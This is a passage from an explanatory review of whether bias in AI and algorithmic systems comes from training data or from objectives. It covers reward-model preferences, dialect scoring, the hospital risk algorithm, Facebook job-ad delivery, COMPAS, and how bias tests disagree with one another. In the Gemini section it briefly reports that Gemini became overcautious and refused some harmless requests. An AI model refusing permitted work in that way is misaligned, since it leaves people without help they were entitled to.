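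One result suggests how this study can be compatible with those that found bias arising in later stages. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. A before-and-after comparison would point to fine-tuning as the cause of both changes. But after the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. The bias only became visible with fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the base model. As with the clinics, two causes combined, and each type of experiment detected one of them.

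Qwen's preference for China could have arisen in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to apply Alibaba's post-training to other companies' base models, and those companies' post-training to Alibaba's base model.

### Shifts in opinion

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared models' answers to survey questions with those of American demographic groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. Models trained with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. One later model also gave nearly all its probability to a single answer on many questions that divide the public. The mathematics of preference training predicts this concentration, but the companies had changed both the data and the training objective, so the comparison could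 not show which change was responsible.

In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared open models before and after post-training and found that it widened performance gaps between American, Indian and Nigerian English. It also brought the models' opinions closer to American ones than to those of some other countries. But it improved results in several languages other than English.

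More recent studies train their own models, so they can vary one thing at a time. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two popular datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers written by a language model. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. GPT-4o's classifications matched human judgements on 92 percent of a sample of 100.

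Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15. The base model and objective were the same, so the difference came from the training examples. A change in stance is a bias between groups only in that the model now agrees with some people more than before.

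Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training on WildChat makes models neutral because its answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. OpenAI had put GPT-3.5 through preference training. A tendency that one model acquires from its training objective can therefore pass to another model through data, and researchers who studied only the second model would attribute it to the data.

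### What reward models prefer

Training a reward model is a separate stage in building many chatbots, and researchers can test the reward model on its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied how far reward models depend on five features of an answer: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A preference for jargon becomes a bias between groups when some groups of users need plain language more than others.

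For each feature, the researchers used a language model to write two answers to each of 100 questions, as similar as possible except that one had more of the feature. For example, one answer about exercise mentions "healthy blood pressure", and the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preferences, and three commercial language models acting as judges.

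Across the five features, the models disagreed with people on 39.4 percent of pairs. The reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness, which they favored much more than people did. They disagreed on only about 15 percent of the pairs about lists, because both favored lists. The reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, roughly 50 percent of the time, though often for different questions. The commercial models acting as judges chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time.

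To see whether the reward models had learned these preferences from their data, the researchers examined 2,500 of the training examples. When only one of two answers had a list, raters had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 percent of the time, which is only a slight preference.

Two things could turn that slight lean into a strong preference. One is a spurious correlation in the data. Jargon may come with real expertise in ordinary answers, and a reward model that cannot separate the two will reward the jargon. The other is the way scores work. If a reward model learns the 54.4 percent preference exactly, jargon adds ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, to an answer's score. When two answers differ only in jargon, the one with jargon then always scores higher. With the penalty that turned 60 percent into 98, preference training would turn an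 even split of the model's answers into about 85 percent with jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models further on new pairs in which the worse answer had more of the unwanted feature. This cut average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. It helped most with vagueness and jargon but made the results for lists and flattery slightly worse, because the reward models had not overvalued those features before.

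Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, so it does not start from nothing even if its training data is perfect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, and traces them to the probabilities that the base models gave to different words. The differences also appeared when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same source and amount of preference data for each base. This agrees with the result of Itzhak and colleagues' swap, and means that a reward model's score mixes the raters' preferences with whatever its base model already favoured.

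### Reward models and African American English

If a reward model scores text in a dialect incorrectly, a chatbot trained on its scores can learn the same mistake. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used grammatical and phonetic rules to translate all the texts into African American English, then checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher.

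All 17 reward models did worse on texts translated into African American English, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model preferred a refusal if the texts were in standard English, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN if they were in African American English. The models also generally gave translated answers lower scores, and they preferred replies in standard English even when the user had written in African American English.

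The results were different for texts that people had written. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, in which people had translated African American English into standard English. Nine of the 17 models gave significantly higher scores to the African American English versions, six to the standard versions, and two showed no clear difference. These texts were not answers to prompts, so they were unlike anything the reward models normally score. But the rule-based translations were also unusual. In an earlier test, readers rated such translations only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and some contain odd spellings such as "uploat". Some of the drop may therefore be due to strange text rather than the dialect. Applying equally strange changes to standard English would help show how much.

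Mire and colleagues found little African American English in preference datasets and suggest that this is partly why reward models do worse on it. They did not test this by training a reward model on more of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found covert prejudice against the dialect even in models with no preference training, such as GPT-2, which suggests another source. It is also unclear what a reward model should prefer. In a study that Mire and colleagues cite, speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Some of these users may therefore be better served by replies in standard English, but none of them benefit when a reward model is less accurate on their dialect.

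### The same preferences under different objectives

The most direct way to isolate the effect of the objective is to train the same model on the same preferences with different algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues did this with PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm, uses a reward model and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. DPO, which worked well for taarof, has no reward model but still measures answers against the reference policy. SimPO also drops the reference policy and compares the average probability per token so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

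The table shows how the stances of a fine-tuned model changed, in percentage points, after preference training on UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset.

| Topic | Algorithm | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | PPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration | DPO | +2 | −12 | +10 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +18 | −17 | −1 |
| Climate change | PPO | +20 | −18 | −1 |
| Climate change | DPO | +1 | −10 | +10 |
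| Climate change | SimPO | +27 | −24 | −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, and they are smaller than the 38-point change from fine-tuning on WildChat. They explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take the same stance. If both answers support immigration, a rater's choice between them doesn't show which stance on immigration the rater prefers. But a change of 27 points on climate change is not negligible, and its direction depended on the algorithm. PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers into supportive ones, while DPO turned them into opposed ones. The algorithms also gave different results on an artificial dataset in which the preferred and rejected answers took clearly different stances.

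These differences come from the training method, because the recorded preferences were identical. The method includes each algorithm's settings as well as its objective, since a stronger penalty or smaller training steps could also reduce a change. PPO also trains on answers that the model writes during training, so the text that the model learns from is not exactly the same.

The fine-tuning data explains the contrast between WildChat and Alpaca, and probably the preference for Japan. The reward models' bias toward lists comes largely from the preference data, since the raters also preferred lists. Their bias toward jargon requires both a skew in the data and an objective that acts on small differences in score. Nobody outside the companies that trained the models can tell how much the data and the objective each contributed to the opinion shifts that Santurkar and colleagues found, or to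 Qwen's preference for China.

The dialect gap is also unexplained. To investigate it, outside researchers could build reward models on several base models, vary the amount of natural African American English in the preference data, and train each with more than one objective. If the gap varied with the base model regardless of the preference data, collecting more preferences from speakers of the dialect would not be enough to close it.

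## What deployed systems show about the choice of objective

In 2019, a group of researchers studied an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Unlike outsiders who study commercial chatbots, they had the algorithm's inputs and scores, knew what it predicted, and could look up how ill the patients were.

### Spending in place of illness

Hospitals run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to decide which patients need them most. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest of these algorithms.

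The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3 percent were automatically put forward for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider it for patients with scores above the 55th percentile.

Bias here means treating equally ill Black and White patients differently. To look for it, the researchers compared the health of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at equal scores. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse diabetes and more severe anaemia.

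The researchers then compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual costs, which it was designed to predict. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. The cost predictions were therefore about equally good for both groups, and an auditor who checked only this would have approved the algorithm.

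Both findings can be true because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, child care, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients. Suppose each illness leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A correct forecast of $8,000 then means four illnesses for the White patient and five for the Black patient, so making the forecast more accurate would not help the Black patient.

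The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many people this affected. They replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real algorithm would probably not match that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

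### What a different label achieved

In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, with the same method and without race as an input. They changed only the label. For each model, the table describes the highest-scoring 3 percent of patients held out of the training data.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
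| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It made little difference by the hospital's own financial standard. The programmes mostly work by preventing emergencies, so the relevant measure is avoidable spending. Patients selected for illness accounted for 18.2 percent of it, compared with 18.7 percent for those selected for total spending.

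This is about as clean a test with the data held fixed as a real system allows, and it shows that the choice of label caused a large part of the gap. The test may not capture the whole gap, because the number of chronic illnesses in the records is also a proxy label. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses, so this number probably understates illness in people with poor access to care.

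The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced the label with an index that combined health and spending, without changing the rest of the model, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

Within days of the study, New York's health and insurance regulators asked UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, in a letter to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. The 84 percent figure comes from past records, so it is not evidence that any hospital enrolled more Black patients. Hospitals also could not rely on doctors to correct the scores, since the doctors in the study corrected only a small part of the difference.

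### Whether this was a data problem

One can object that the data was at fault after all, since the spending figures reflected unequal care. Whether this objection is right depends on what a developer who believed it would do.

Collecting more patient records of the same kind would not have helped. They would have made the model's estimates of future spending more precise, but those estimates were already good.

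Balancing the groups would not have solved the problem either. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct the records of 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, and estimated how many examples it needed to learn each group. The estimates for the two races differed by a factor of about 1.4 among patients labelled high-risk because of their total spending, but did not differ significantly when the label was chronic illness. This evidence is indirect, because the method measures how similar the high-risk patients of each race are and does not decide who gets care. But it fits the explanation that the label was at fault, not the size of the groups. On chest X-rays, where the label was a diagnosis, Gulamali and colleagues used the same method to change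 which groups they collected data from, and this reduced the gaps in accuracy by 29 to 96.5 percent.

The inputs also mattered. Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses, but one cost $8,000 last year and the other $6,400. A model that receives only the illnesses must give both patients the same score, even if it is trained to predict spending. If it also receives last year's bills, it will predict spending more accurately but give the second patient a lower score.

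In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel trained two models to predict spending, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate the real one. One model used all 150 available inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, however many places the programme had.

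Their explanation applies to any proxy label. Suppose two drivers each got two speeding tickets last year. Police ticket half of all offences in the first driver's district and a tenth in the second's, so the drivers probably committed about 4 and 20 offences. If drivers' yearly offence counts tend to move halfway back to an average of 10, the first driver will commit 7 offences next year and get 3.5 tickets, while the second will commit 15 and get 1.5. A model that uses the district as an input will predict tickets better, but it will rate the safer driver as the greater risk.

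Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when a model is trained on a proxy, leaving out an input improves predictions of the real outcome if, among people who are alike in the other inputs, that input correlates positively with either the proxy or the real outcome and negatively with the other. The proof assumes that the input has a linear effect on the prediction. Developers can measure the correlation with the proxy but usually have to guess the correlation with the real outcome, because they use a proxy when they lack records of the real outcome. If the proxy differs from the real outcome only by random noise, adding inputs generally improves predictions.

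Researchers still disagree about what to call the problem. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) cites the health study as evidence that training data can be a source of bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) classifies the same case as a mismatch between what the hospital wanted to know and what the algorithm predicted. Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that developers must change the data, "specifically, the labels we give it". All three describe the same facts, but a developer who treats this as a data problem and buys more insurance claims will have wasted the money. That is a practical reason to count the label as part of the objective.

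Unequal care was still a cause, because spending would have been a much fairer label if the health system had spent equally on equally ill patients. But the developer controlled only the choice of label.

### The price of reaching young women

In online advertising, the objective can create a gap even without a misleading label. An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses an audience (targeting), and the platform decides who in that audience sees the ad (delivery). Delivery depends partly on an automatic auction against other advertisers and partly on the platform's predictions of who will respond. Bias here means that men and women in the targeted audience have different chances of seeing the ad.

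Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that they intended to reach men and women equally. Fewer women than men saw it because showing an ad to young women costs more. Many advertisers want to reach them, especially those between 25 and 34, according to the Lazaridis Institute, a business institute at a Canadian university. Lack of interest does not explain the gap, since women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it.

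Suppose an employer advertises an engineering job to an audience that is half men and half women, and it bids the same amount for everyone. If other advertisers outbid it for 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men, then 60 percent of the people who see its ad will be men. This can happen without any prediction about who likes engineering. The algorithm only has to buy views cheaply, and shops selling clothes or cosmetics can unknowingly outbid the employer for women's views.

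An employer could correct this by running a separate campaign for women and paying the higher price, but on Facebook that is now often impossible. After American civil rights groups sued, the company stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode in the United States, and later in Canada and the EU. The rule that prevents employers from excluding women also prevents them from paying extra to reach women.

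### Predictions about who will be interested

Some job ads are shown mostly to women, so price cannot explain every skew in who sees ads, because a higher price for reaching women would tilt every ad towards men.

Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, separated the causes by keeping the audience settings the same and varying one thing at a time. Campaigns with larger budgets reached a larger share of women, as expected if women are more expensive to reach. Changing the ad's content changed the audience far more. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male, and ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85 percent female.

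People's reactions to an ad could have caused the skew, if more men clicked in the first hours and the platform then looked for similar viewers. To test this, the researchers made pictures so transparent that people saw a blank square but software could still detect the image. Delivery was skewed about as much as with visible pictures. Viewers couldn't have reacted to images they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have predicted from the picture itself who would be interested.

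Those predictions presumably come from records of what men and women clicked before. Even accurate records can lead to exclusion. Suppose 3 percent of men and 2 percent of women click on ads for mechanics, and an employer can afford 1,000 views. Showing the ad only to men gets 30 clicks, while showing it to 500 men and 500 women gets 25. A system that predicts clicks from sex alone and maximises them will therefore never show the ad to a woman, although women would have supplied two out of every five clicks in the even split. Real platforms use many other details about each person, so the result is less extreme. Preference training exaggerates majorities among raters in a similar way.

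In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested whether differences in qualifications explain gender skew in who sees job ads. They compared ads for jobs that need the same qualifications but attract different workforces, such as delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more are women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a more male audience than the Instacart ad, a result that differences in qualifications cannot explain. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so a large advertising platform can apparently operate without it.

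### Rulings and remedies

European regulators have since acted on similar experiments. Global Witness, a campaign organisation, paid to run real vacancies from a jobs site on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures. KVIA, an American broadcaster, reports that Facebook showed ads for mechanics mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women, with similar results in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. In reply to an earlier complaint, Facebook had said that its system tries to show people "ads they will be most interested in", which accurately describes the objective that the complaint was about.

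On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination means that a rule or practice looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. Meta's failure to show that its algorithm did not discriminate was enough for the ruling, so the institute did not have to find the mechanism inside the algorithm.

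In Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group that brought the case, says Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, along with age, interests and location. The tests had also shown some ads reaching certain age groups more than others, but the institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

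France's equality body, the Défenseur des Droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, finding that Facebook's system treated users differently by sex when delivering job ads (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). It recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it would do. According to NDTV, Meta said it disagreed and was "assessing our options". Neither body can force the company to change its algorithm, so the rulings matter mainly as support for later lawsuits.

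In June 2022, Meta settled a US Justice Department lawsuit over housing ads by agreeing to build the Variance Reduction System, which it later extended to job and credit ads. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares the viewers' sex and estimated race with those of everyone in the chosen audience, then raises or lowers the ad's bids to narrow any gap. The settlement required the gap to be no more than 10 percent by the end of 2023 for 91.7 percent of housing ads by sex and 81 percent by estimated race. Court supervision was due to last until June 2026.

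The system leaves the record of past clicks unchanged and adds a second goal to delivery, so it is a practical test of changing the objective. Imana, Shen and colleagues evaluated it in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) and found that it reduced the gaps. But advertisers paid more per person reached, so the same budget showed the opportunity to fewer people. The settlement allows this because compliance depends only on the difference between groups. An ad that would have reached 1,000 men and 500 women could comply by reaching 400 of each, which leaves the women worse off too. The researchers also designed an alternative that reduced the gaps while reaching more people in every group at a lower cost, so the loss of reach came from this system's particular design.

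### A correction that ignored context

In February 2024, Google made the opposite mistake when an attempt to prevent bias produced inaccurate pictures. Its chatbot Gemini had just begun generating images of people. SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024) reported that users found it showed racially diverse people in historical settings where that was wrong. Pictures of German soldiers in 1943 were among the best-known examples. The images were biased in the sense that they systematically misrepresented who belonged to certain groups. Google stopped Gemini from generating people about three weeks after launch.

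Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, explained the failure in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably does not want them all to be one ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless requests altogether.

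The purpose of the tuning was reasonable. A request for "a doctor" leaves the person's race open, so a model that always draws a white man adds an assumption the user never made. A request for a German soldier in 1943 or for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's own examples, states or implies the person's race. Gemini needed to tell the two kinds of request apart. A rule that rewards variety in every picture works for the first kind but not the second, and it would look successful on any test made up mostly of open requests. Researchers have since built benchmarks for this distinction.

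According to Google, the errors came from a correction applied on top of the image model. If that is right, adding more photographs of German soldiers to the training data would have done little good, because the tuning would still have favored variety. Raghavan does not describe how the tuning worked, so it is unclear whether the correction was a matter of data or of objective. Google might have added instructions to users' requests, which involves no training. Or it might have trained the model on examples of varied groups but included too few historical scenes, in which case better examples could have fixed the errors.

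Google also had reason to describe the problem as narrowly as possible, and its post stresses that the feature was separate from the company's search engine and underlying AI models. The explanation is still plausible because the pictures were wrong in the way such tuning would make them wrong, but nobody outside Google could test it by turning the tuning off and repeating the same requests.

### What outsiders can find out

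The health study shows that an algorithm's scores alone can mislead outsiders about whom it favours. By comparing each patient's score with their laboratory results and diagnoses, the researchers found that the algorithm disadvantaged Black patients. The scores alone might have suggested that it favoured them, since Black patients made up about 12 percent of the study's records but 18 percent of those the algorithm selected automatically, and their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients. The researchers also had the patients' bills, which let them rule out poor spending predictions as the cause, and the data to retrain the model, which let them show that the label mattered.

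Outsiders who study advertising have far less information than Obermeyer and colleagues had, but they can run experiments on the live system, which Obermeyer and colleagues did not do with patients. They can place two ads with the same target audience, budget and timing and change only the job. If different groups of people see the two ads, the platform responded to the content, and prices that affect both ads equally cannot be the reason.

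Researchers can't tell from such an experiment how the platform arrived at its predictions. Meta has said that gender is among the inputs, but that doesn't settle the question, because removing gender might change very little. A person's interests often indicate their gender, as the objects in a photograph did in the experiments on image collections. To find out, researchers would need to retrain the delivery model without gender or with a different objective, and only Meta can do that.

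A few well-documented cases are also weak evidence of how often objectives cause bias. Researchers study systems they can access or already suspect, and newspapers report failures that are easy to see. A badly chosen label in a small lender's credit model could go unnoticed for years, and an algorithm with a well-chosen label would not attract a famous study.

The health algorithm is a partial exception, since there is separate evidence that its label was common. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type and measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The bias in the other nine could be larger or smaller, depending on how unequal care was among their patients and how much of that inequality their inputs captured.

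## Studies that keep the model and change the evaluation

The hospital algorithm's scores predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The algorithm therefore treated the two groups equally by one measure but not by the other. Researchers have found similar conflicts in criminal justice, chatbots and image recognition by keeping a model as it is and changing how they evaluate it. Bias here still means a difference between groups in errors or treatment, but which differences count depends on the measure.

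### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores American criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of offending again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as higher-risk and gives these results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

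| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| New arrest, among those rated higher-risk | 63% | 59% |
| Rated higher-risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that the program was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, pointed to the second row, where a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, and concluded that the program was fair. Both sides used the same scores and arrests.

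Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single identity connects the four rows:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate (p) is the share of people in a group who have a new arrest. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who have a new arrest. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rated low-risk. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a new arrest whom it rated high-risk.

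In this example, the tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people have a new arrest and the tool rates 350 of them high-risk. Those 350 are 60 percent of its high-risk ratings, so it gives about 583 in all, and about 233 are wrong. The false positive rate is 233 out of the 500 people without a new arrest, or about 47 percent. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, the tool correctly rates 210 people high-risk and gives 350 high-risk ratings in all, so 140 are wrong. The false positive rate is 140 out of the 700 people without a new arrest, or 20 percent.

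So if base rates differ and the tool's high-risk ratings are sometimes wrong, a tool with equal PPVs cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar conflict among three conditions for scores that are probabilities. The scores must be calibrated, meaning, for example, that in each group 70 percent of the people with a score of 0.7 have a new arrest. The average score must also be the same in both groups among people with a new arrest, and among people without one.

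Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people with a new arrest. In the group of 1,000 with a base rate of 0.5, the scores add up to 500. If the 500 people with a new arrest average 0.7, their scores total 350, and the other 500 people average 0.3. If people with a new arrest also average 0.7 in the group with a base rate of 0.3, the others average 0.13. The averages for people without a new arrest can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

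### What the theorems leave open

The theorems allow a smaller gap in false positive rates than COMPAS had. Suppose the program had missed 48 percent of new arrests among Black defendants, as it did among white defendants, and its PPVs had stayed the same. The identity then gives a false positive rate of about 33 percent for Black defendants, compared with the actual 45 percent and with 23 percent for white defendants. The base rates and PPVs therefore account for about 9 points of the 21-point gap, and the lower miss rate for Black defendants accounts for the rest. By Chouldechova's calculation, however, closing the gap completely while keeping PPVs equal would mean missing about 70 percent of new arrests among Black defendants.

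The base rates may also be wrong. They count arrests, and Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the groups' base rates can differ even when their behaviour is the same. New arrest is a proxy label, like spending in the hospital algorithm. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset also raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake affects the predictive values a good deal but hardly changes the error rates on which ProPublica based its case.

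The theorems hold however the scores were produced, so a judge who estimated risk by instinct would face the same conflict. Changing the model or its training cannot remove this conflict unless the model's predictions become perfect.

Which measure matters most depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova imagines a court that gives everyone rated high-risk the longest sentence allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and a gap of 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not reoffend. If a high score instead brings help, such as a place on a treatment programme, a false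 positive gives someone help they did not need, while people wrongly rated low-risk miss out on help.

There is a good argument for calibration too. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently by race.

### Three bias tests for the same models

Bias tests of chatbots disagree because they examine different behaviour under the same name. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) used three common methods to rank five language models for gender and nationality bias. They used the same 31 nationalities with each method, so differences in the groups covered could not explain differences in the results.

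The first method was BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. Some stories do not contain the answer, and a model that relies on stereotypes will guess. In the second, the researchers sent the models about 350 loaded questions per category, such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?", and another language model rated each answer from 0 (extremely biased) to 10. The third used 300 prompts that differed only in the person's gender or nationality, and software measured how positive each reply was. A model scored worse the more its distribution of positive and negative replies differed between groups.

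The model rankings differed widely between evaluations. For nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the model as judge and third on the tone of its replies. For gender, Flan-T5-XL came first with the model as judge and last on tone.

In one BBQ story, for example, the narrator brings a British and an Iranian friend to an event and wishes they had brought only the Iranian friend, because "the other one" was rude to all the guests. When asked who is rude, Llama 3.1 8B replied that the question was not answerable. This was scored as an error because the story identifies the British friend as the rude one. But a model that is equally cautious about British and Iranian people is not treating them differently. The researchers scored BBQ by the share of correct answers, which mixes bias with caution and reading ability.

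The judge's scores were sometimes odd. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan replied, "They are competitive", and the judge gave this 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. A longer Llama answer about historical, social and psychological factors got 5 and counted as biased, possibly because it repeated the word "obsession". The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models being ranked. The test of tone is flawed too, because a model that gave every prompt the same useless reply would get a perfect score.

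The study shows that a company choosing a model for low bias could end up with a different one depending on the test it used. Averaging the three scores would not help much, because guessing from stereotypes and writing more warmly about some nationalities are different faults. The study covers only five models and does not compare the rankings statistically, so it cannot show how much these tests usually disagree.

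### Surveys whose results depend on the format

Many studies of cultural bias give a language model a survey and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the results stay the same despite changes that should not matter. They gave five leading models of the time 180 questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. Across versions, they listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and asked for either the text of the chosen option or only its number.

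On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of people in different countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that. Two researchers using different formats could therefore find that the same model resembled different countries.

A fairer baseline would be how much the same format changes move people's answers. Khan and colleagues chose several of the changes because survey researchers know that they affect people. If reversing the options moved people's answers by 0.05 and a model's by 0.15, the model would be three times as sensitive to the order as people, but comparing the model's shift with the difference between countries would not show this.

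An indirect test also gave unstable results. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 600 job application letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked models which applicant they preferred. Requiring an explanation before the rating had a large effect for some values, such as long-term versus short-term thinking (0.77 on their measure), and almost none for others, such as attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Telling the model it was a career coach instead of a hiring manager also changed some preferences.

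They then asked models to answer as people from a particular country would. Even when software had optimised the prompts, the models' answers were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. With a prompt from earlier research, the ratio was 6.14. A researcher trying to predict what Nigerians think would therefore have done better to ask people in almost any other country in the survey than to ask one of these models.

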